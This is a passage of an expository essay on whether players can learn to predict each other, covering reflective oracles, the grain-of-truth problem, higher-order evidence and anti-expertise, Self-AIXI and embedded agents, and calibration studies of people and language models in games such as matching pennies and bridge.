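The theorem also covers patient players, but the proof is longer because they might follow predictable patterns that reward or punish each other over time. Suppose both forecast well for a long stretch. Neither can expect to gain much over the rest of the match, since the game is almost zero-sum and each could get about zero by tossing a coin. If the matcher were nearly sure of the opponent's next action, she could win almost a full unit now and toss coins from then on, gaining more than she expects to. Both players must therefore keep randomising for many rounds in a row. A player who does so is exactly indifferent between playing Heads in all of those rounds and playing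 Tails in all of them, and Foster and Young prove that such indifference also has probability zero.

The problem depends on players optimising exactly. Foster and Hart's smoothly calibrated players avoid it because they can randomise without being exactly indifferent between actions. They give up a tiny amount of expected payoff and become far easier to predict.

### An oracle for matching pennies

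If the matcher's program predicts her opponent's program by simulating it, and his does the same to hers, each simulation contains another and neither program ever finishes. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a theoretical device that avoids this regress, the *reflective oracle*. Given a program and a number p, the oracle answers whether the probability that the program outputs Heads is above p. It answers correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random. The program may itself consult the same oracle.

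A program could ask an oracle whether its own output is more than 50% likely to be Heads, then output Tails if the answer is yes and Heads if it is no. A fixed answer of yes or no would be false. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes half the time, which makes the program output Heads with probability exactly one half.

In matching pennies, suppose the matcher asks the oracle whether her opponent is more than 50% likely to play Heads. She plays Heads if the answer is yes and Tails if it is no. He asks the same question about her, but plays Tails if the answer is yes and Heads if it is no. If he were more than 50% likely to play Heads, the oracle would always answer yes to her, so she would always play Heads. The oracle would then always answer yes to him, and he would always play Tails, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out a probability below 50%,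 so he must play Heads exactly half the time, and so must she. Both players are best-responding to correct forecasts, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this device in 2016 to give the first general solution to the grain-of-truth problem. It is also the last result in Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Wyeth and colleagues later completed the proof for Kalai and Lehrer's setting. They take the set of all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, which includes every ordinary computable strategy. Since programs can be listed, a player can give each of these strategies a positive prior probability. The best response to such a prior is also a program that consults the oracle, so every player's prior already gives it positive probability. Each prior therefore contains a grain of truth, and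 Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up playing Heads and Tails with nearly equal probability.

This doesn't contradict Nachbar's result because the set doesn't satisfy his purity condition. For example, one strategy queries the oracle in round t for what program number t would do, then does the opposite. A deterministic strategy with number 500 differs from this one in round 500, and the same holds for every other number, so no deterministic strategy in the set matches it in every round. This strategy also has a number, and in the round with that number the oracle has to answer at random.

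Wyeth and colleagues have two replies to Foster and Young. First, their own framework doesn't allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers, because a program has to be able to compute the payoffs. Second, exact indifference is no longer a coincidence. Some programs never finish running, and the oracle can determine which actions count in place of their missing output. This influences the players' beliefs enough to make two expected payoffs exactly equal. The first reply changes the problem, since a number picked at random from a continuous range is almost never computable. The second is stronger, but it assumes an oracle that is consistent with all the players' calculations at once.

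When players don't know a game's rules, Bayesian reasoning alone isn't enough. Leike shows that an unlucky prior can make a Bayesian agent behave very badly. For example, the agent may believe exploring is so dangerous that it never explores, and so never learns otherwise. The remedy is *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, then draws again. The probability that such an agent is playing an almost best response tends to 1 over time.

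### What the oracle costs

No program can act as a reflective oracle, but some of these oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can keep revising its answer to each question so that it converges to the correct one. Nothing indicates when the answer is close enough, so an agent that must act now could be using an answer that will later change completely.

Learning can also be slow. A common prior halves a program's probability for each extra bit of length. If the opponent's strategy takes a 1,000-bit program, w is 2^−1000, and the earlier limit allows errors of ten percentage points or more in up to about 35,000 rounds.

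The players must also all use the same oracle, and many are possible. Take the game of Chicken, in which a driver should go straight only if she is at least 90% sure that the other will swerve. Suppose each driver asks an oracle whether the other is at least 90% likely to swerve. One consistent oracle tells Alice that Bob will swerve and tells Bob that Alice will go straight. Another consistent oracle does the reverse. If Alice consults the first and Bob the second, each hears that the other will swerve, and they crash. Either oracle would have worked if both had used it, so sharing an oracle means that the drivers have already agreed on an equilibrium.

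Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Their construction proves that rational players can predict one another without contradiction, but it gives agents from different designers no reason to expect that they will.

### A forgiving partner can be impossible to learn

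The results so far concern players with conflicting interests. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that learning can fail even when the partner is willing to cooperate. Alice and Bob each choose one of N actions, and Alice earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. She doesn't know Bob's strategy, but she knows that he forgives mistakes, meaning that if she commits to any one action, her long-run average payoff will be the same whatever happened earlier. She wants to do as well in the long run as if she had played the best single action from the start.

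If Alice eventually settles on one action, Bob can play at random until she has almost certainly settled. After that, he plays the action she was least likely to settle on whenever she has just played it, and otherwise keeps playing at random. With ten actions, she usually earns 0.1 per round when she could have earned 1 by repeating that action.

If she never stops exploring, Bob can work out how long she is likely to stay with each action before trying another. He can then play at random for that long and match her only if she stays longer, so she nearly always switches before he starts matching. Algorithms that choose at random whether to settle or keep exploring also fail. With ten actions, any algorithm loses at least about 0.32 per round with some forgiving partner.

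Earlier algorithms had guarantees because they assumed a limit on how long a partner takes to adjust. Loftin and Oliehoek point out that even fictitious play, in which a partner best-responds to the frequencies of past actions, breaks this assumption. If Alice plays one action for 100 rounds and then switches, such a partner needs about another 100 rounds to follow her. The time she has to wait to learn what the switch is worth grows with the number of rounds they have already played.

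Loftin and Oliehoek's Bob is a strange cooperator. He designs his strategy to defeat Alice's algorithm, and the theorem ignores his own payoffs. A partner who also wanted to match her would have no reason to do this. When Alice's algorithm might either settle or explore forever, Bob's strategy may not even be computable, and no one yet knows whether some computable algorithm succeeds with every computable partner of this kind. They propose assuming that Bob adapts only when it makes sense given what he believes about Alice. One version assumes that he uses the simplest strategy that does best against those beliefs, and another limits how many levels deep he reasons about her.

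### Do language-model agents meet the condition?

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) argues that language-model agents can approach equilibrium without special training. Kang assumes that an agent draws one opponent strategy at random from its current beliefs and best-responds to that, rather than maximising exactly over all its beliefs. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most the probability that two independent draws would differ, compared with exact maximising. If it gives one strategy 90% and another 10%, the loss is at most 0.18, and at 99% and 1% it is at most 0.02. As evidence concentrates the agent's beliefs on one strategy, sampling becomes almost as good as exact maximising.

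One of the proof's several assumptions excludes games in which every player would get less by openly committing to a single action than the worst payoff the others could otherwise force on them. In matching pennies, for example, a player who commits to Heads or Tails loses 1, while tossing a coin guarantees an average of 0. Kang takes this restriction from the economist Thomas Norman, who found in a 2022 paper that players in the remaining games can avoid Nachbar's conflict by learning only about situations that come up in play. Kang's theorem therefore does not cover the games in which Foster and Young proved that prediction fails.

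Another assumption is the grain of truth, which requires the opponent's real strategy to be on the finite menu of strategies the agent considers. In Kang's experiments, each agent starts every round by picking a strategy from the menu to describe its opponent. It then simulates its own options against that strategy and plays the next action of the option that does best. The opponent does the same, so its real strategy is this whole procedure, while the menu contains much simpler rules, such as cooperating until betrayed and then retaliating for three rounds.

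Suppose a menu contained only "always choose J" and "always choose F". An opponent that picks a new label after the first round might play J and then F, which neither strategy allows. Kang argues that the menus in the experiments are adequate because a wrong label drops out once it predicts an action that doesn't occur. But eliminating wrong labels doesn't add a missing one. The theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the agent keeps playing the plan it selected, whereas in the code the agent selects a new one each round. The prompt also includes a warning that the opponent may change strategy, and an instruction to give priority to recent behaviour if it does. A Bayesian who was sure that the menu contained the true strategy wouldn't need that warning.

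The menu can still be good enough if both agents quickly settle on compatible labels and keep to them, because their play then matches the menu's predictions. The experiments made such agreement likely. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played five games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for at least 200 rounds. In the main test, the prompt described a cooperative strategy and told each agent to strongly expect it from the other. Towards the end of the matches, agents using Kang's method followed the cooperative path in at least 99.5% of rounds in every game. The same model never did so when it chose actions directly or predicted only the next move. When the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations, Kang's method followed the path in 73% to 79% of rounds, and the other two methods did so in at most 15%.

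Kang describes this main test as a check on whether agents with favourable beliefs can carry out a cooperative plan. It shows an advantage for planning ahead, but the prompt supplied the grain of truth, and the scores count actions rather than measure forecast accuracy. Using agents from different developers, with different menus and no shared hint, would be a much harder test of the grain-of-truth assumption.

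### Checking one's own convergence

Dawid's theorem implies that a Bayesian agent is certain it will be calibrated, even if its prior excludes the truth about the other agents, so its confidence is not evidence that it will learn to predict them.

The agent can, however, test whether its prior contains a grain of a given size. Suppose the matcher with 101 coins is compared with a rival forecaster who always gives a 90% chance that the opponent will repeat his last action. If one of the coins is real, the probability it gives the opponent's actions is never more than 101 times hers. By Ville's inequality, the rival's probability has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the real coin's, and therefore at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 2,020 times the matcher's. In the match between two players who took each other for coins, it reaches that level in round 24, and she can conclude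 that her list is wrong.

A prior that covers more strategies is more likely to include the opponent's true one, but it is much harder to refute. Suppose an agent assumes only that her prior gives the true strategy a probability of at least 2^−1000. If her forecasts stay around 50%, even a rival forecaster who predicts every action perfectly would need more than 1,000 rounds to show that this assumption is wrong. Until then she can't tell slow learning from no learning, so she has good reason to limit her losses in a way that doesn't rely on her forecasts converging.

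A player facing a rational opponent with private payoffs shouldn't take balanced frequencies or average earnings near zero as signs that the two have learned to predict each other, because both also occur when neither has. With a cooperative partner, steady results show only how he responds to her current action. To find out whether he would respond better to a different one, she must keep playing it for longer than he takes to adjust, and she may not know how long that is.

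## Judging the reliability of one's own predictions

A player who may never learn to predict her opponent can still check how her past predictions turned out. Suppose the matcher has made 100 predictions at 90% confidence, and only 55 were right. Her model now gives Heads a 90% chance again. Her evidence about the opponent supports that figure, but her track record suggests that her confident predictions are little better than guesses.

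Philosophers call the second kind of knowledge *higher-order evidence*, evidence about how well one has judged one's other evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport. She then notices that she is flying at 10,500 feet, where a lack of oxygen can impair people's reasoning without their realising it. Her fuel gauge reading and her sums have not changed, but she now has a reason to trust the result less.

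### Unreliable and anti-reliable predictions

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish two kinds of bad news about one's own faculties. An *unreliable* faculty doesn't track the truth well, while an *anti-reliable* one tends to be wrong. The matcher's method is unreliable if half of her predictions are right and anti-reliable if only 10% are.

Someone who learns that their judgment is unreliable should be less confident in it, which also makes them more responsive to other evidence. In one of Egan and Elga's examples, a man with a declining memory believes that a student's name is Sarah, then hears someone call her Kate. He starts out 99% sure that her name is Sarah if he ignores the decline, and 90% sure if he allows for it. Suppose he is 20 times as likely to hear this if her name isn't Sarah. His confidence then falls to 83% in the first case and 31% in the second.

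An *anti-expert* is someone whose opinions on a subject are reliably wrong. Anti-experts other than oneself are easy to deal with, because one can believe the opposite of what they believe. *Epistemic Self-Respect* (Christensen, 2007) retells Egan and Elga's story of a geologist, Professor X, who learns from Professor Z's record that Z's beliefs about geology are highly inaccurate, and then discovers that she is Professor Z. She can't keep her opinions while regarding them as mostly false, so she should change them, and once she does, she is no longer an anti-expert.

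Whether reversing her forecasts helps the matcher depends on what caused her errors. If she has been recording Heads as Tails, reversing them solves the problem. But if her opponent does the opposite of whatever she currently believes, the reversed forecasts will be wrong too. Learning this undermines any definite opinion she might form, and Egan and Elga argue that the only stable response is to suspend judgement.

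### A limit on self-distrust

Egan and Elga also prove a limit on how mistaken a rational person can think she is. As Christensen explains, they assume that her *credences*, or degrees of belief, obey the laws of probability. They also assume that she is certain what her credences are and that her beliefs about them are reasonably accurate. They measure errors with the Brier score.

From these assumptions, the limit takes only a line of algebra. Suppose the matcher's credence in Heads is c, and she knows this. By her own estimate, there is a probability of c that Heads comes up and her squared error is (1 − c)², and a probability of 1 − c that Tails comes up and it is c². Her expected score is therefore

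c(1 − c)² + (1 − c)c² = c(1 − c)

which is never more than 0.25. The same is true of the average over any number of forecasts. She can't expect her current forecasts to do worse than a forecaster who says 50% about everything.

The limit is much tighter for someone with definite opinions. Suppose she is 90% confident about the next move of each of 20 opponents. Her expected score is 0.09, and her actual score would be 0.81 if all 20 forecasts were wrong. She can give that outcome a probability of at most 10%, because it requires her forecast about the first opponent to be wrong. She can still expect two of the 20 to be wrong. She can also be certain that all of last year's forecasts were wrong, because the limit applies only to her current credences.

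Even modest self-doubt can make a person's probabilities inconsistent. The encyclopedia article describes someone who thinks there is more than a 5% chance that she is badly wrong about a claim, meaning that she is either over 99% confident of it though it is false or under 1% confident though it is true. If she is over 99% confident and knows it, she gives the claim less than a 1% probability of being false, so she can't consistently think she has more than a 5% chance of being badly wrong. The conflict remains even if she is only 98% sure that her confidence is above 99%. Her chance of being badly wrong is then still below 3%, with less than 1% coming from the claim being false and at most 2% from having misjudged her own confidence.

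### An opponent who acts against one's beliefs

Suppose the opponent has a copy of the matcher's program, so he can work out her credence c in Heads, and he plays Heads with probability 1 − c. If she knows this, she is coherent only when c = 1 − c, so her credence must be 50%. The expected Brier score of that forecast is 0.25, the worst that the limit allows.

If he instead plays Tails whenever c is at least 50% and Heads otherwise, he is like the opponent who falsifies every forecast, except that he responds to what she believes. No credence is stable, so if she is coherent and knows her own credence, she can't be certain that she is facing this opponent.

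A player could believe that her opponent will play Heads exactly when her credence in Heads is below one half, if she didn't know her own credence. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that her credence is below one half. She then gives Heads a 50% probability, which is coherent. But 50% is not below one half, so he plays Tails. She could have predicted that if she had known her own credence.

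In *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*, Raleigh describes how philosophers have responded to such cases. In Earl Conee's example, a machine makes people believe their brain is in a certain state exactly when it isn't. Conee thinks a person attached to the machine should suspend judgement. She would then know that she doesn't believe her brain is in that state, which implies that it is, so she would have to avoid drawing an obvious conclusion. Roy Sorensen finds this unacceptable and argues that a rational person should refuse to believe she is in such a situation, however strong the evidence. Raleigh replies with a case that doesn't depend on evidence about machines. A person who considers the thought that she is not in her current total mental state can work out by logic alone that she can't take a stable attitude to it.

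A player would be unwise to refuse to believe that the opponent exists. Anyone with a copy of her program could build such an opponent, and after losing 50 rounds in a row she has strong reason to think that someone did. But her actions don't have to follow from her credences. She can toss a coin and break even on average whatever she believes.

### Devices that defy announced predictions

A machine can make a predictor wrong without access to any beliefs. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone tells the box it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. This *counterpredictive device* is deterministic and simple to build, yet any prediction someone announces to it will be false.

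Someone who knows what another person has told the box can easily predict what the box will do. Prediction is difficult only for the person whose own prediction goes into the box, because that prediction helps cause what the box does. To predict the box's light, she must first predict her own prediction. Doing so gives her new information, which changes her prediction, so she has to predict it again, and so on without end. Knowing more about the past or having a faster computer doesn't help.

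Michael Scriven's 1965 version is closer to an opponent in matching pennies. His device has the same information as the predictor and simulates the predictor's calculation instead of hearing the prediction, so the result may depend on which of them finishes first.

A person facing Ismael's box can know what will happen, since she can say "green" while privately being certain of red. Her belief is true even though her announcement is false, so she isn't an anti-expert. The matcher can't keep her belief true this way against the opponent with a copy of her program, because he responds to the belief itself.

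A prediction can also affect events in a way that makes it come true. If someone asks a machine what answer it is about to display, it can't display a wrong one. Ismael thinks decisions work the same way. Other people have to work out what an agent will decide, but the agent can't be wrong about it, because its answer is the decision. It can then use the decision as new information when predicting other things. An agent therefore doesn't have to forecast its current choice as it would an opponent's, although it may still have to forecast its later choices.

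### How much trust an agent owes its own beliefs

Egan and Elga's limit depends on agents being certain of their own credences. Christensen questions this assumption by examining a principle of *self-respect*:

p(A | p(A) = n) = n

An agent's credence in A, supposing that her credence in A is n, should be n. This principle follows from coherence if she is both certain and correct about her credences. Supposing something she is already certain of changes nothing, so her conditional credence in A is the same as her actual credence in A, which is n.

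Christensen argues that even an ideally rational agent shouldn't be certain of its own degrees of belief. People can be wrong about what they believe and how strongly, and nobody has good enough evidence to be certain that their introspection is flawless. In the paper's counterexample to self-respect, psychologists report that most people have a slight tendency to think they are the Messiah, with a credence of about one in 10,000. If you suppose that you have this credence too, the probability that you are the Messiah is still less than one in a million, because millions of others have the same credence.

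This reasoning works only because you doubt that you have the credence. Christensen contrasts this with the case of a person who is 80% confident of sun tomorrow and 90% sure that this is her credence. She suspects that she is an optimist and thinks that, if her credence is 80%, the real probability of sun is 60%. The laws of probability then require her credence in sun to be between 54% (0.9 × 0.6) and 64%, so 80% is incoherent. Christensen concludes that Egan and Elga's main insight is correct even though one of their assumptions isn't. The better an agent knows its credences, the less it can coherently distrust them. A program that can read its own forecast from memory therefore can't distrust that forecast much without revising it.

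The same arithmetic applies when one person judges another's credences. If Christensen's wife has nearly the same credences about the weather as he does, and he knows what hers are, he can't coherently regard them as far too optimistic while keeping his own. The same is true of two copies of a forecasting program if each can see the other's output.

Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, makes a different objection. Whatever may be true of ideal agents, Bommarito describes cases in which real people become more rational by regarding themselves as anti-experts. Suppose, for example, that an opponent in matching pennies repeats his last move 70% of the time, but the matcher can't shake the feeling that he is about to switch. If she follows her hunches, she loses an average of 0.40 per round. If she regards herself as an anti-expert and does the opposite, she gains 0.40.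 Egan and Elga could reply that she really believes he will repeat himself, and that her hunch is only an unreliable signal she has learned to interpret. The disagreement then depends on whether a persistent hunch counts as a belief.

### Correcting confidence by one's record

If a rational agent can't think of itself as unreliable, it has no obvious reason to correct itself. Egan and Elga answer that it should come to believe it *has been* an anti-expert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article objects that a belief about one's past self gives no reason to change one's present opinion. It also objects that the calculation in the example of the student's name starts after the man has lowered his confidence from 99% to 90% and doesn't explain why he should lower it.

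In *Second Guessing*, Roush gives a rule, called *Re-Cal*, for correcting one's confidence. A person should change her credence in a claim to the objective probability that the claim is true when she has her current credence in it. If her 90% predictions come true 55% of the time, she should lower the next one to 55%. If they come true 97% of the time, she should raise it to 97%. Roush derives the rule from the *Principal Principle*, which says that a person's credence in an event should match what she takes its objective probability to be.

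Roush argues that an agent can coherently describe itself as unreliable before making the correction. The laws of probability alone don't determine how credences must relate to objective probabilities, so a credence of 90% doesn't contradict the belief that the objective probability is 55%. Holding both violates only the Principal Principle, and Re-Cal repairs the violation. This requires the agent to have imperfect knowledge of its own credences.

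The conflict with Egan and Elga is smaller than it appears. If the matcher accepts the Principal Principle and is nearly certain of both her credence and her record, her credence must be close to 55% by Christensen's arithmetic. Roush's account makes sense of her state between learning about the record and acting on it, but doesn't allow her to remain in that state.

A corrected forecast also has its own track record, so it can be corrected again. Roush argues that this need not go on forever, because each further correction requires new evidence. Suppose the matcher has lowered a forecast from 90% to 55%. Of all the rounds in which she forecast 55%, she can check the new forecast only against those in which she made that same correction. With 100 such rounds, the standard error of the observed frequency is about five percentage points, but with ten it is about 16. She should stop correcting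 when she runs out of evidence, which may be after the first correction.

This reply assumes that the events don't depend on her corrections. Against the opponent who plays Heads with probability 1 − c, where c is her forecast for Heads, her 70% forecasts come true 30% of the time, so she lowers them to 30%. After this correction, Heads comes up 70% of the time in those rounds. Her latest forecast keeps turning out wrong as new evidence arrives, and it would still be wrong if she stopped correcting it for lack of data. To find the stable forecast of 50%, she needs a model of how he reacts to her.

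People judging their own predictions may also count the same evidence twice. Roush discusses two friends who are equally good at arithmetic and work out different shares of a restaurant bill, $43 and $45. If one of them uses her own calculation to break the tie, she counts it twice, because it is already what made her confident in her answer.

Statistical forecasters can make a similar mistake when they correct a model using outcomes it has already learned from. Suppose an opponent plays Heads eight times in a row against the matcher who forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2). Her forecasts averaged 77%, which was 23 percentage points too low. But those eight rounds have already raised her next forecast to 90%, and adding 23 points would give an impossible 113%. She should estimate the correction from rounds the model hasn't used, such as matches against earlier opponents.

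An agent must also not use its own opinions to check its predictions. The encyclopedia article describes a doctor who has evidence that he is unreliable but counts each diagnosis as correct because he is confident in it, so his record soon looks excellent. A poker program would make the same mistake if it guessed which cards an opponent had folded and then counted the guess as a successful prediction.

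It is hard to say how far a poor record should override good reasoning. In an example by Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz, Anton and Ana reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and only Anton has reasoned correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under one rule, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion, so Anton's better reasoning makes no difference. Under another, both should be 60% confident in Anton's conclusion, because the evidence supports it. Ana can't follow this rule, because she has no way of knowing that she made the mistake.

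### Agents that predict their own actions

Computer scientists have built self-prediction into formal models of ideal agents. This work builds on *AIXI*, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a program could produce, gives simpler ones more prior probability, and plans the best course of action over the whole future. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed *Self-AIXI*, which replaces most of this planning with predictions of its own behaviour.

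Self-AIXI has one set of beliefs about its environment and another about which policy it is following. For each available action, it estimates the total reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as its self-model predicts. It chooses the action with the highest estimate. These choices become part of its history, so the self-model learns to predict better choices, which improves the estimates.

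An inaccurate self-model can lead an agent to choose badly. For example, an agent might have to choose between taking 4 points and stopping, or going on to a second choice that earns 10 points if it acts well and none if it acts badly. If it thinks it has a 30% chance of acting well, it expects 3 points from going on, so it takes the 4. At 50%, it expects 5, so it continues. An agent that underrates itself may take the 4 points every time and never find out how well it would have done.

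Catt and colleagues argued that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually acts as well as AIXI. One assumption was that Self-AIXI's real policy is among those it considers possible, but they didn't construct a set of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues did so with a reflective oracle, which lets the agent's beliefs about itself contain a grain of truth. Sharing an oracle is less of a problem here than between separate agents, because a single agent can reasonably use the same one to model itself and its environment. Their result shows that a consistent Self-AIXI exists, but the proof of convergence also relies on a technical condition that nobody has shown to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

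### From oneself to similar agents

Self-AIXI learns about its policy from its actions and about its environment from its observations, but it keeps these beliefs separate. It therefore learns nothing about other agents from its own behaviour, even if they run the same program. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) remove this separation in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each hypothesis of their *embedded Bayesian agent* describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. When the agent acts, it updates its beliefs about which universe it is in, and therefore about the other agents in that universe.

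Suppose such an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its partner is an exact copy, which will make the same choice, and a 50% chance that the partner is unrelated and equally likely to cooperate or defect. The agent also gives itself a 50% chance of cooperating, whether or not the partner is a copy.

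If the agent cooperates, the probability that its partner cooperates is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. If it defects, the probability is 25%. The expected payoff is therefore 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 for cooperating and 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2 for defecting. The agent cooperates, as it would whenever the probability of facing a copy was above 3/7 (about 43%).

The agent can make this comparison because it is uncertain about its own actions. If it were certain that it would cooperate, the probability of its partner's action given that it defected would be undefined. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require the agent's beliefs to give every action a positive probability.

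Similarities between agents are likely to be common, since AI systems can share a base model and separately designed systems can arrive at the same solution to a problem. A preference for simple hypotheses also strengthens the inference from one's own behaviour to that of others. A universe with two copies of one agent can be described by a shorter program than a universe with two unrelated agents, so an agent that favours short programs will treat its own behaviour as evidence about others from the start.

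Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions of itself and others converge to the truth if its prior contains a grain of truth, which must now cover the agent's own behaviour too. To meet this condition, they construct sets of hypotheses that include universes containing such agents, using either reflective oracles or a similar device of their own.

Their agent follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Under *causal decision theory*, which recommends the action with the best effects, the argument for cooperating fails because the partner's choice doesn't depend causally on the agent's, and defecting earns more whatever the partner does. A causal version of the agent would put the chance of its partner cooperating at 50% regardless of its own choice, so it would expect a payoff of 1.5 from cooperating and 3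 from defecting.

Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential theory because it makes new forms of cooperation possible and suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent the effects of an intervention. A causal decision theorist could accept both points and still think the agent is treating a correlation as an influence. A small mathematical detail can determine which decision theory an agent follows. Wyeth and colleagues note that one formula in the original Self-AIXI paper doesn't update on the agent's latest action, which would make Self-AIXI follow a kind of one-step causal decision theory. They think the omission was probably a mistake.

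The two sides disagree about using similarity to choose an action, but both can use it for ordinary forecasting. If the matcher learns that her opponent runs her program, she can ask what she would do in his place and use the answer as a forecast. Both she and the cooperating agent still need to know how similar their opponents are to them, since two copies with different instructions or information may act differently. If the cooperating agent assigns a 50% chance to facing a copy when all its partners are unrelated, it earns an average of 1.5 per game by cooperating, when it could have earned 3 by defecting.

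## How well people and language models know when their predictions of others are right

### People

People are usually overconfident when they predict how others will behave. Dunning, Griffin and colleagues (1990), in *The overconfidence effect in social prediction*, asked participants to predict which of two responses a particular peer would give in each situation, and to estimate how likely each prediction was to be right. Some participants made predictions about their roommates, and others about people they had interviewed. In all five studies, accuracy fell well short of confidence. The book *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports a gap of roughly 10 to 15 percent across more than 10,000 predictions people made about themselves and others.

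Dunning and colleagues found two sources of overconfidence. The more confident participants were, the more they overestimated their accuracy. They also did badly when they predicted that someone would act differently from most people, and their confidence didn't reflect how often these predictions were wrong. For example, if 80% of students would lend a classmate their notes, a student who predicts that her roommate would refuse needs strong evidence to be right more often than not.

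Experts can do much better in a game they know well. After the auction in contract bridge, one player, the *declarer*, has to win a certain number of tricks. Whether he succeeds depends on hidden cards and on how the others play. In 1987, Gideon Keren asked players to estimate the declarer's chances before play began. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, while the amateurs were overconfident.

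In *Calibration and incentives*, Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022) repeated the experiment with 190 amateurs at tournaments in Warsaw. Contracts that players thought almost impossible succeeded about 40% of the time, and those they thought almost certain succeeded about 75% of the time. Paying for accuracy made no difference, although the payments were small. Declarers gave about the same forecasts as the defenders who were trying to stop them, so wishful thinking can't explain much of the error.

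Feedback may explain why the experts did well. A bridge player has to judge the declarer's chances in almost every deal and learns minutes later whether the declarer succeeded. An expert has done this thousands of times. People seldom find out whether they predicted a roommate's behavior correctly. But amateurs also see the result of every deal, so prompt feedback can't be enough on its own.

The kind of result people get as feedback may matter too. In *Unskilled and optimistic*, competitive bridge players predicted their results for whole sessions and stayed overconfident, even though they received accurate feedback after each one. A session's single result combines many separate judgements, so it is hard to learn from. Experts may be well calibrated because they have long practice with single deals, each of which tests one forecast. People who judge probabilities well may also be more likely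 to become experts.

### Playing well without predicting well

With human opponents, researchers can compare a forecast only with what the person did. Xie and colleagues avoid this limit by having language models play hide-and-seek against programs with known rules. Some are simple, such as one that repeats an action after a win and switches after a loss. Others are recursive reasoners that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Before each round, the researchers can look up the true probability of the program's next action. If this is 70%, a forecast of 70% has zero error, whereas its Brier score would average 0.21 because the action is random. For the recursive reasoners, the researchers can also look up the program's *belief*, the probability it assigns to the model's next action.

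The payoffs are those of matching pennies, with the seeker trying to match the hider's choice, so a player who chooses by coin toss averages zero over a 50-round match. Larger models did not reliably do better. Against a second-order reasoner, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 4.9 points per match as seeker, and the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13.0.

Asking a model to write down its prediction before acting had mixed effects. When GPT-5.4 had to state the opponent's strategy, the opponent's next action and the best reply, it did 9.0 points better per match as hider against the second-order reasoner. With a similar format, Qwen2.5-32B did 27 to 32 points worse per match against the simple program that switches after a loss, although some of the prompts also differed in other ways.

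Training improved one language model's play even though its forecasts remained poor. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on past games labelled with the best action, and it went from losing about 14 points per match against the second-order reasoner to roughly breaking even. A version trained to write down its prediction before acting also improved in both roles. On six recorded games, this version's forecasts had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 36 percentage points, down from 41 before training but still worse than the 23 that a constant forecast of 50% would have produced. Its payoff could still improve because in this game it matters only whether a forecast is above or below 50%.

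A model's payoff can improve while its predictions get worse. In a small test of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B's average loss as seeker fell from 13.7 to 4.3 points per match, while the share of the opponent's actions it predicted correctly fell from 70% to 60%. A model can also act consistently on poor predictions. In another run, the model's stated prediction, best reply and final action agreed more than 99% of the time, but its forecasts had a typical error of 34 percentage points, compared with 28 for always forecasting 50%.

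Training directly on the true probabilities worked better, but mainly when the prompt described the opponent's type and settings. With this description, Qwen2.5-7B's typical error fell from 28 points to 10. In a new set of games, removing the description raised the error from 11 points to 23. Xie and colleagues then continued the training with the description missing from half of the examples. When tested without a description, the resulting model had an error of 18 points, compared with 22 for a model trained with the description in every example. Forecasts of the first- and second-order reasoners improved, but forecasts of the simplest learner got worse.

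### Using a belief and inferring one

GPT-5.4 also had difficulty working out what its opponent was thinking. But when Xie and colleagues gave it the exact rules by which the opponent updates its beliefs, its forecasts were within 0.1 percentage points of the true probability in 52 of 54 decisions.

Without the rules, the model's forecasts had a typical error of 25 points over 24 matches. When it was also asked to report the opponent's belief, the error was 24 points, a difference that chance could explain. Its belief reports had a typical error of 16 points, worse than the 11 points it would have had by always reporting 50%. The histories did contain useful evidence, since a predictor trained on other games had a typical forecast error of 14 points from the same observations. However, that training had also taught the predictor what these opponents were like.

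Xie and colleagues then put a belief into the prompt and checked whether GPT-5.4 chose the best response to the opponent's true probabilities. It did so in 36 of 54 decisions (66.7%) when given its own reported belief and in 52 (96.3%) when given the correct one. Its typical forecast error also fell from 21 points to 12 with the correct belief. Correct beliefs led to better choices than beliefs taken from other matches, so the improvement didn't come merely from having a number in the prompt.

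However, knowing what the opponent expects makes the right choice almost obvious. If GPT-5.4 is hiding and the seeker expects it to choose Heads, the seeker will probably choose Heads too, so GPT-5.4 should choose Tails. The experiment shows that GPT-5.4 can make this choice when someone else has inferred what the opponent expects. The experiment used recorded games, so it doesn't show how an opponent would have adapted to the improved choices.

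### Confident captures in chess

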